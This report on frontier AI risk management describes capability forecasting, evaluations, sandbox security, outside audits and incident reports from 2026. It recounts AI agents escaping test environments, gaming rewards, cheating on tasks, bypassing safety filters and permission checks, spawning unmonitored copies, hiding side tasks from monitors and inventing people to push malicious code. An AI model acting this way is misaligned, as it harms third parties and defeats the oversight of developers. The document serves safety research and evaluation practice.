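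A faster fall in loss may not bring an equally large gain in ability. On 5 December METR published a research note about OpenAI's losses, which break their earlier trend while two indices of model capability do not. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports METR's hypothesis to explain the difference, which is that models vary in how well they use longer outputs. For now, a developer that sees its loss fall faster than expected has good reason to test for dangerous abilities sooner, but cannot tell from the loss how large those abilities are.

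### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI put a planned training run on hold because of safety concerns. These arose from the July break-in at Hugging Face and from preliminary evidence that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's policy. Astra was not involved in the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI's own tests could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and that the company would slow its development until it had the right safeguards.

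OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research systems, attacked them to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring. Separately, its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run was still on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety, and its policy had committed it to pause once a model reached the Critical level.

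OpenAI said that before the large run it would do smaller-scale training and evaluations to see how the models behaved, check that its safeguards worked and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that the models act as intended and accept human oversight. These conditions are sensible and resemble the small-model tests a forecaster would want. But OpenAI did not say what scores or failure rates would count as passing, so an outsider cannot tell whether a later decision to resume met these conditions.

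The announcement is more specific about security and monitoring. Code written by a model has to run in stronger isolation, and a single break-in should no longer give access to the internet or to other internal networks. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. OpenAI aims for the monitoring system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

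OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the model activity it monitors. This percentage applies only to the compute that runs the monitored models, so eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) overstated it by comparing it to giving up a fifth of an advanced computing cluster. OpenAI wrote that the wider security work also brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and on 18 August a significant number of Astra jobs still had to be moved to the new environments.

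In September a research model got past the new defences by using a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days and training restarted on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed with tighter security and no internet access. It is unclear whether the large run that OpenAI put on hold in August has started.

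The episode shows that a leading company can hold back its largest planned run and stay in business. It is weaker evidence that companies will act on forecasts, because OpenAI acted after a real break-in and tests of a model it had already trained. OpenAI was also adding protections to models that already existed, whereas an assessment before training should ensure that protections come first. The September incident suggests that a run should also not start until somebody has tried to break the new protections in the environment where the training will take place.

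### Planning a model whose weights will be public

The decisions a developer makes before training matter more if it intends to publish the weights, because it cannot correct those decisions after release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) advise such developers in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They work for Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and for Z.ai, which develops the open-weight GLM models.

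Tse and colleagues recommend estimating the "anticipated safety gap", the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguars intact and the same model with them removed. The gap tends to widen as models grow. Suppose refusal training holds the invented developer's models to 5% of the hacking tasks. Removing the refusals would raise the score by 22 percentage points at 16 units of compute and by 45 points at 64 units, but tests of the safeguarded models would show no difference between the two. They therefore want developers to consider the gap when choosing the size of a model and how much to invest in safety training.

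Tse and colleagues also advise developers to select the training data carefully. Further training can undo refusal training, but a model may never learn a dangerous ability if the hazardous material is left out of its training data. They cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted harmful retraining much better than models that developers had tried to fix afterwards, with no loss of performance on unrelated tasks.

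Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has limits. A user can supply the missing information in a prompt or let the model search for it. Researchers also do not yet know which material produces which abilities. This is probably a greater difficulty for hacking than for biology, since a model can learn much of what an attacker needs from the ordinary programming material it needs to learn to program. A developer that relies on filtering should train small models with and without the suspect data, compare their scores on the dangerous tasks, and base its forecast for the full training run on the filtered models.

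The same advice is useful to a company that plans to keep its weights private, because the effects of filtering the data remain if somebody steals the model. Tse and colleagues also argue that a model for open release should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability, because its developer cannot monitor users or withdraw access. If the hypothetical developer wanted to publish its weights, it might lower its threshold from 60% to 45%. The planned run would then exceed the threshold on the central forecast, even without the new methods.

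### Is a forecast enough to hold up a costly run?

The invented developer's forecast runs from 37% to 64% before anyone allows for new methods, reinforcement learning or tools. A sceptic could fairly say that stopping a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars because of such a range looks reckless. Forecasters have also overestimated danger before, when they expected a much larger share of novices with AI to complete laboratory tasks than did. A company that had cancelled a model because of that forecast would have given up a useful product to prevent a risk much smaller than it thought.

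The usual reply is that security takes longer to build than a model. gw cites outside estimates that the largest training runs last three to four months, while RAND thought that some of the measures for its highest security level would take years. A developer that waits for a dangerous test result before starting on such measures will have the model's weights for a long time without them. The reply is weaker for protections that take weeks to build. OpenAI restored a limited and more secure way of running code fairly quickly after the July break-in, although moving everything else took much longer.

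A vague forecast cannot prove that a model will be dangerous or that it will be safe, and the developer may be unable to recall the model once it exists. How strong the forecast needs to be depends on the decision. A modest chance of crossing a threshold is enough to justify starting security work early, because the next model will probably need it anyway. Delaying the run by a few months requires better evidence, and cancelling it requires much better evidence, such as similar results from several forecasting methods or a dangerous ability already visible in a smaller model.

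Most of the cost of a delay comes from discovering the problem late. If idle chips cost the hypothetical developer $1 million a day, its two and a half months of waiting would cost about $75 million. It could have avoided the delay by starting the security work two and a half months earlier. A developer can make the forecast when it orders the chips, long before it has a date for the run.

Competition is a harder objection to delay to answer, because a company that delays alone may lose customers and staff while a rival trains a similar model with weaker protections. Anthropic had agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but softened that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). In August it said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. Axios'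 *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that neither company was stopping.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to meet a set milestone. Loss has an advantage over compute as a basis for these limits because it also reflects improvements in data and algorithms. Pachocki accepts that publishing the figures shows competitors where OpenAI stands, but he considers shared safety measures more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

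Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A limit on loss would not cover reinforcement learning, so a company that had reached it would have a reason to get more from that stage, and Lorica notes that reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own. Companies could also use the wait to find better training methods, then improve quickly once the limit was lifted. A common limit would need to cover both loss and scores on dangerous tasks after all training is complete, which again raises the problem of forecasting those scores before the run begins.

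## Testing for dangerous capabilities during and after training

Once training has produced a checkpoint, the developer can start measuring the model's capabilities instead of forecasting them. A score means little unless readers know how the developer obtained it. A model that solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks may be unable to do better, but it may also have refused most of the tasks or lacked the right tools.

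### Four kinds of test

Automated question sets are the cheapest tests to run. A computer marks the answers, so the developer can test every checkpoint. The better sets also show how human experts do on the same questions. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes one that OpenAI built for biology. Scientists with doctorates wrote down laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that could not be found online. They then introduced a mistake into each, described the result and asked what had gone wrong. Twelve experts answered 52 of these questions to provide a human baseline. Even a good question set measures only what a model knows and how it reasons, not whether someone could use its advice in a laboratory.

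In an agent task, the model gets a computer, some tools and a goal, and works on its own. A program then checks the result, for example whether the model found a piece of information hidden on another machine. Agent tasks show whether a model can carry out a long series of steps, but the model can fail for reasons unrelated to the dangerous skill. In OpenAI's hacking tests, common problems were wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and giving up too early. So a later model that is better organised could score much higher without knowing more about hacking.

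For work with no single right answer, such as a plan for a complicated experiment, specialists can grade the model's answer against a list of what a good one would contain. They can notice when a plausible plan would fail in practice. Grading by specialists is slow, and they may disagree, so some developers have another model apply the specialists' list. This is faster, but the grading model can make mistakes that a specialist would not.

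The fourth kind is a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model and compare how well they do. Only a trial measures marginal risk directly, because it also measures what people can do without the model. Trials are also the slowest and most expensive kind.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, describes in *Frontier Capability Assessments* how companies combine these tests. They can first compare the new model with one they have already judged safe. If it is more capable, they test for the skills that attackers lack. If it has those skills, they can simulate a large part of the attack, possibly with human participants. In the worked example of chemical and biological attacks, the model's largest effect was to raise the chance of producing a working weapon from 10% to 30%. A question set can show that the model knows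 something relevant to that step, but estimating the 30% would require a trial.

### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, whose results fell far below the forecasters' predictions. The trial recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory in Massachusetts. Of the participants, 76 were randomly assigned to use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen requests.

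Participants got goals but no instructions, and had to work out which methods and materials to use. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the study, but the funders had no authority over its design.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Chance could easily produce a difference this small. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding compared with 55%, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the four main tasks (the core three and a measurement task).

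With so few people finishing, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all five tasks, including a preliminary one on measuring liquids. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have had no effect or even lowered success a little, but a threefold improvement on a typical task is unlikely. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

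The participants may also have used the models less effectively than they could have. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. However, the people who used the models most did no better at growing cells, so more use would not necessarily have helped.

The result applies to novices using models from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available only in the later part of the trial. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case, since later models are more capable and people are getting better at using them. The trial also did not include obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, so it cannot be used to estimate how often a whole attack would succeed.

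As of September 2026, Anthropic's newest model came in two versions with different safeguards, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic thought the model still fell short of replacing the rare experts needed for a new kind of weapon, but was not certain. The 2025 trial measured much weaker models, so it is not evidence that a model like this one is harmless.

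### Drawing out the most a model can do

Elicitation is the effort testers make to find out the most a model can do. They can give the model better tools, let it try repeatedly, train it further on similar tasks, or test a version trained not to refuse. A score without this effort is a lower bound on what the model can do, since an attacker might try harder than the testers did.

Repeated attempts can make a very large difference. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

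1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65, or 65%

Independence is a strong assumption. A model could also score 10% by always solving one task in ten and never solving the other nine, and it would still score 10% with ten attempts at each task. If it solves half the tasks 20% of the time and never solves the rest, ten attempts raise its score to about 45%. The developer has to run the repeated attempts to find out which case applies.

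Extra attempts are only useful to an attacker who can tell which one worked and can tolerate the failures. A hacker looking for weaknesses in public software can test each result privately on their own copy. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. They thought this might be practical for a well-funded group working in private, but a serious obstacle for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network. In a biology laboratory, a single failed attempt can take weeks.

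The invented developer's model shows how much the result depends on these choices. The figures are illustrative, and the threshold is 60 of the 100 hacking tasks.

| Version tested | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| As customers would use it | 5% |
| Trained not to refuse | 50% |
| The same, with better tools | 58% |
| The same, after further training on hacking | 68% |

The developer could truthfully report any of these numbers, so it should decide before testing which version, tools and number of attempts the threshold applies to. Otherwise it could choose the version that passes.

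### Testing the model a thief would have

A thief can remove the safeguards and, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, can also train the model further for a harmful purpose. So in the invented case, the thief would have the model that solves 68% of the tasks. A developer that tested only its product would measure a 5% success rate and conclude that ordinary security was enough.

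Tests of the product are still necessary because they show whether the safeguards work for customers. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should report results both with and without safeguards. A model can pass a test with safeguards because they are strong or because it knows little that is dangerous, and only a test without them shows which. Anthropic's September system card mostly follows this approach. Anthropic chose between the more and less protected versions of the model based on each test's purpose, and used a version with no safeguards for some tests.

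The most detailed public attempt to measure the worst case came from OpenAI in August 2025, before it published the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI accepts in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that assessing such a release should include a reasonable range of ways a malicious group could alter the model. Wallace and colleagues therefore played the part of an attacker with strong technical skills, specialised data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time. The attacker could train an existing model further but not build a similar one from scratch.

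The researchers first used reinforcement learning to cut the model's refusal rate to almost zero, with no loss of general ability. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser, and another on hacking, with a computer terminal. They compared both with OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below "High", the level of ability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards.

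The biology version improved a great deal, partly because it had stopped refusing. On one set of expert-written questions, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the biology version beat the experts' score of about 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and it beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, by a single point. Further training made little difference to hacking ability. The original model had never refused hacking tasks, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses as an agent. In simulated networks, none of the models succeeded without hints.

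OpenAI concluded that the altered model stayed below High in both fields and published the weights. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they might have missed some of the model's ability, because their training data was limited and their tools were simple. They also had not given rival open-weight models the same further training, so the comparison may have made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was.

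In an outside review, METR (2025) reports that OpenAI at least partly addressed all six of METR's most urgent recommendations, but did not publish clear criteria for deciding whether the model's scores reached High. OpenAI said it had set thresholds internally in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see that the altered model mostly scored below o3, but not how close it came to the High threshold.

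Later work has not produced a standard method. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* finds it still unclear how to estimate rigorously what a model could do after realistic tampering. In one study it cites, filtering dangerous biology out of the training data made a model over ten times as resistant to harmful retraining as later fixes did. Filtered models still need to be tested, however. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes research in which further training could recover knowledge that developers had tried to keep out of specialised biology models.

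No frontier developer appears to have published a later study with the same design. The reassuring result for hacking may not hold for newer models, because gpt-oss failed mainly at general agent skills, which have improved greatly since.

### When to test, and how much margin to leave

An early checkpoint is hard to test because it has not yet learned to follow instructions. The Frontier Model Forum suggests measuring how well it predicts scientific or technical text, which can give a continuous signal before ordinary tests work. Once ordinary tests work, it makes more sense to space them by effective compute than by the calendar, since ability depends on compute. If the invented developer's run accumulates 64 units of effective compute evenly over four months, testing at every doubling from 8 units means testing after two weeks (8 units), one month (16), two months (32) and four months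 (64).

The developer has to act before a score reaches its threshold, because the model keeps improving between tests. In the invented developer's forecast, the log-odds of success rise by 1 with every fourfold increase in compute, or 0.5 with every doubling. The threshold of 60% is 0.41 in log-odds. If the developer tests each time compute doubles, it should act once a checkpoint reaches 0.41 − 0.5 = −0.09, which is a score of about 48%.

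The developer needs a further margin if it tests checkpoints without the later training and tools that a thief might add. If these improve the model as much as a fourfold increase in compute would, they add another 1 to the log-odds, and the developer has to act much earlier.

| Growth in compute between tests | Score at which to act | Score at which to act, allowing for later training and tools |
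|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 36% | 17% |
| 2 times | 48% | 25% |
| 1.4 times | 54% | 30% |

If the trend holds, the checkpoint at one month would solve about 27% of the tasks, which is far below 60% but above the 25% at which the developer should act. A checkpoint that could reach 60% with more training would exist before the two-month test. Acting means confirming that the security for a dangerous model is already working, or pausing until it is. The developer can keep a smaller margin by testing more often or by doing the extra training itself on some checkpoints, but both cost money.

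These figures need a further margin for chance and delay. A model that would solve 25% of a very large set of tasks could easily solve only 21 of these 100 by chance. If a test begins at two months and takes two weeks, the model in training will have gained about four percentage points by the time the results arrive. An eight-week human trial would take half the training run, so the developer can use one to check its threat model but not to get timely warnings during training.

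Developers can also watch for bad behaviour during training. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview had begun writing notes to an imagined reviewer and gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company went back to an earlier checkpoint, discarding three days of reinforcement learning, and changed the training tasks. Testing only the finished model would have left far more training to undo.

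Developers should run the full set of tests at the end of training, on the version they intend to use. Which tests to repeat after an update depends on what has changed. If only a filter has changed, the underlying model's capabilities are the same, but the developer needs to retest the safeguards. If the model has new tools, the developer should repeat the agent tasks. If the weights have changed, the developer should at least repeat the automated tests, with and without refusals, and run the slower ones if the scores have risen.

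Anthropic often assesses a model's dangerous capabilities by comparing it with another of its models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not exceed the abilities of the company's most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. This saves effort, but a model that is weaker overall can still be stronger in one dangerous field. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, may need its own tests even if the model's ordinary scores are lower.

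Developers should compare each updated model with the last model that went through the full set of tests. If five updates in a row each raised the log-odds by 0.2, the invented developer's score would go from 27% to 31%, 35%, 40%, 45% and then 50%. No single step would look alarming, but together they would raise the score as much as a fourfold increase in compute.

### How tests mislead

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is more capable. In September 2026, the version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range for one of Anthropic's danger levels on a test of running online influence campaigns. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. That interpretation is reasonable given the test's flaws, but it leaves open whether the model has reached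 that danger level. If a developer treats every inconclusive result as a pass, its models will pass more easily as its tests become saturated.

Low scores can be just as hard to interpret. Someone who saw only gpt-oss's score of zero would have mistaken its refusals for ignorance. Testers can read a sample of the failed attempts and sort them into refusals, faulty tools and real mistakes. They can also compare the result with the forecast. If the invented developer expected 50% without refusals and measured 30%, it should look for a fault in the test before concluding that the model is safer than expected.

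A model could also deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic found no instances of this when it monitored Mythos 5.1 in internal use. But the model was also among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected, which the company took as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. The lack of detected sandbagging is therefore less reassuring than it would be for a model that could not hide it. Further training on the task offers a partial check, because it rewards the model for succeeding. A sudden jump in performance after very little training would suggest that the model already had the ability.

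A model's ability to recognise tests causes the most trouble when the developer is testing how the model is inclined to behave. Testers used to look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning. But Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's statement from February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use "even when this awareness is not verbalized". Counting the times a model mentions being tested therefore underestimates how often it recognises a test, by an unknown amount.

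Monitoring real use can help fill this gap. Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 getting around safety filters or permission checks, or starting copies of itself with the checks switched off, to finish users' tasks. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, but at a rate of 0.01%, 10 million completions would include about a thousand such cases. Models can also mistake real use for a simulation, as Anthropic's models did when they attacked real companies.

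These problems limit what a good result can prove. Zhang quotes machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month, Anthropic warned that clearly ruling out its next danger threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible" with current methods. A low score can still count as evidence of safety if testers made a serious effort and the test was hard enough. Such a score is much stronger evidence about a model far below a threshold than about one just under it.

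### Running the tests safely

After the incidents of 2026, Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It paused its own cyber tests briefly, cyber tests by outside organisations for longer, and its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. By the end of August, both kinds of test and most of the paused training had resumed with new protections.

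Anthropic moved its high-risk cyber tests to stronger isolation and began using its own models to look for weaknesses in that isolation. It also added a live monitor that checks for attempts to leave the test environment and unexpected internet access. The monitor blocks these actions before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Previously, the company monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. OpenAI has made similar changes, including monitoring reinforcement learning, which it required after its pause in August.

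Many tests take place on other organisations' computers, so Anthropic has asked everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- The environment has no internet access by default, and somebody checks this before every test.
- Before a large set of runs, the model tries to find a way out under close human supervision and with no internet connection, ideally inside a second sealed environment.
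- The testers confirm that each task can be solved.
- The instructions list the permitted targets and actions, and tell the model not to use the internet instead of telling it that there is none.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and stops any run that goes out of bounds.

Two of these practices also make the results more accurate. A model given an impossible task may look for a target elsewhere, as OpenAI's agents seem to have done, and its failure doesn't measure its skill. An instruction not to use the internet still applies even if the environment is misconfigured, whereas a model falsely told that it has no internet access may mistake a real company for part of the exercise.

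Safety and realism can still conflict. Real attackers use the internet, so a sealed test may underestimate what a model could do for them. Anthropic allows exceptions for tests of unreleased models if it and the testers can establish that they would reliably detect and stop a model that went outside its limits. Testers can also simulate the outside world. When Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that rewarded cheating or could have done so, it used another language model to invent the result of every action. The model attacked what appeared to be other organisations' systems, but there was nothing real for it to damage. However, such a test is better evidence of what a model would attempt than of whether it would succeed.

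Anthropic has not published how often its live monitor misses an escape or stops a harmless run. A missed escape can harm people outside the test, and stopping a harmless run can make a model look less capable than it is. Developers could estimate both error rates by planting known violations and harmless look-alikes among their test runs. They also need to recheck the isolation of their test environments as models improve. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, the model used a weakness in its environment to read files it was not supposed to reach, an incident Anthropic rated as low in severity.

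## Using red teams, outside experts and independent reviewers

A developer that writes, runs and grades its own tests can make the same mistake at every stage. Outsiders may notice what the developer's staff overlooked. But "external testing" can mean any of four jobs, and a good result in one is weak evidence about the others.

### Four jobs for outsiders

A red team is a group that plays the attacker. To test a model's safeguards, its members try to get harmful help from the version of the model that customers would use. They change their approach after each refusal, whereas a standard test sends a fixed list of requests. AISI's testers got past some of DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals by repeating the request a few times, which a test that sent each request once would have missed.

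Red teaming the security around a model's weights takes different skills from testing the model itself. These red teamers know how to break into networks and buildings, and their goal is to steal the weights file. They might target a supplier's account, a forgotten copy of the weights or an employee with a grievance. The group that got access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 had a member who worked for a contractor, and no test of the model could have revealed that route.

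Specialists such as biologists can check the threat model. In the worked example of chemical and biological attacks, the developer assumed that a group with a workable plan had a 20% chance of getting the materials. If a specialist persuaded the developer that 40% was more realistic, the expected deaths added by the AI model would rise from 20 to 40 a year, even though its test scores would stay the same.

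An independent reviewer examines the whole assessment and checks whether its conclusions follow from the evidence. The reviewer might find a threat model that nobody tested, or an inconclusive result that the developer counted as a pass. Reviewers can also disagree with the developer's interpretation of its own evidence, as METR did in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

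OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm safety claims or provide more evidence about them. OpenAI also expects these assessments to protect against blind spots. The definition fits the red teaming of safeguards well, but evaluating the model alone will not reveal blind spots in the company's security or threat models.

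### What makes outside work informative

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues, as METR does, that testing this late misses the risks from a company's internal use of the model, and that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Apollo evaluates AI models and wants to do embedded work itself, so it stands to benefit if companies accept the argument.

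Outsiders therefore need access to unreleased models, both with and without safeguards. Red teams attack the protected version to test its safeguards, and tests of the unprotected version show how much help a successful attacker would get.

Time matters more than it may seem. Suppose a tester finds a way past the invented developer's filters about once every 40 hours on average, an illustrative figure, and that these discoveries come at random. The chance of finding nothing in *t* hours is

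e^(−*t*/40)

The chance that the tester has found nothing is still 55% after three eight-hour days, and falls to 5% after three working weeks.

Few people have all the expertise needed to assess a frontier model. A virologist can tell whether a laboratory plan would work but may not know how a model can mislead its testers. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks for experience in assessing frontier models, including knowledge of how such tests go wrong. The company works with METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which is a sensible mix if each works within its own expertise.

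Reviewers also need the freedom to publish unwelcome results. If a company can choose which reviews to publish, readers who see three favourable ones can't tell whether it withheld any unfavourable ones.

Reviewers with no stake in the result are hard to find, because much of the money in this field comes from people who work at AI companies. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These were unrestricted donations, and Transluce took no revenue from the companies themselves. Disclosure lets readers judge the conflict, but an organisation that could lose a third of its income still has a reason to be careful about offending its donors.

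### Levels of assurance

Two reviews can reach the same conclusion from very different amounts of evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. They differ from RAND's security levels, which grade how strong an attacker the defences can withstand. A badly run company could receive a high assurance level if the audit was thorough enough to establish its failings reliably.

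At level 1, which Brundage and colleagues call the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly reach conclusions about a particular system. At level 2, they see more non-public information, take less on trust and consider the risks of the company as a whole. At level 4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They don't think levels 3 and 4 are feasible yet, so for now every audit depends partly on the company's honesty.

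Auditors at the higher levels look beyond the model because sound tests of individual parts can still give the wrong picture of the company. For example, the invented developer's model might refuse every dangerous request while a contractor's laptop held an unprotected copy of the weights. The paper therefore includes information security, particularly theft of the model, as one of the four kinds of risk an audit should cover. Auditors might need to interview staff and see training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, and minutes of its safety decisions.

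Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to list their assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. If an auditor approves the invented developer's security when 30 people can access the model weights, the finding should lapse when 200 can. The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would get work from such a system. But the argument that companies should not audit themselves does not depend on who makes it, and it is familiar from other industries.

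### METR's study of unreleased models

In May 2026, METR published the broadest outside study so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to some non-public information, including how they used those models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) sets out three questions: what the companies' internal agents were capable of, whether they would attempt harmful actions, and whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes these as means, motive and opportunity.

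The harm was a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. On the agents' means to do this, METR found that they could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Claude Opus 4.7, which made nothing across four runs when given $5,000 and four days of internet access to make as much money as it could.

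When tasks were hard, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits in order to finish, or to look as if they had. After METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. An agent might start a rogue deployment simply to get more computing power for its task. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

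On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many harmful actions but varied in quality and had weaknesses.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months.

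The break-in at Hugging Face two months later fits the study's conclusion fairly well, although it was not quite a rogue deployment in METR's sense because staff had started the agents for a test. It also exposed a weakness in the reassuring half of that conclusion, which depends on somebody investigating, because OpenAI had been slow to act on warnings. Readers of the May study had good reason to ask each company how quickly it investigates alerts.

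METR thinks this kind of periodic study of a company is a more promising way to assess misalignment risks than evaluating a single model at release. Its conclusion covers only the models and safeguards it examined in early 2026, and both have changed a great deal since.

### The AI Security Institute's findings

In August 2026, the UK government's institute, AISI, reported problems that partly concerned its own testing. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July test with open internet access in which agents exceeded their limits 19 times. Seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network over 122 runs, with the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 of the runs, about 8%, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations.

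Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions over 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it had never seen a model try to deceive real people in this way.

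The 8% figure is a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed, so faulty instructions don't fully explain the behavior.

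AISI also could not be sure whether the agent knew that its targets were real, so its researchers recreated the test in simulation in October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This seems right, because otherwise a model could excuse almost anything it does in a test.

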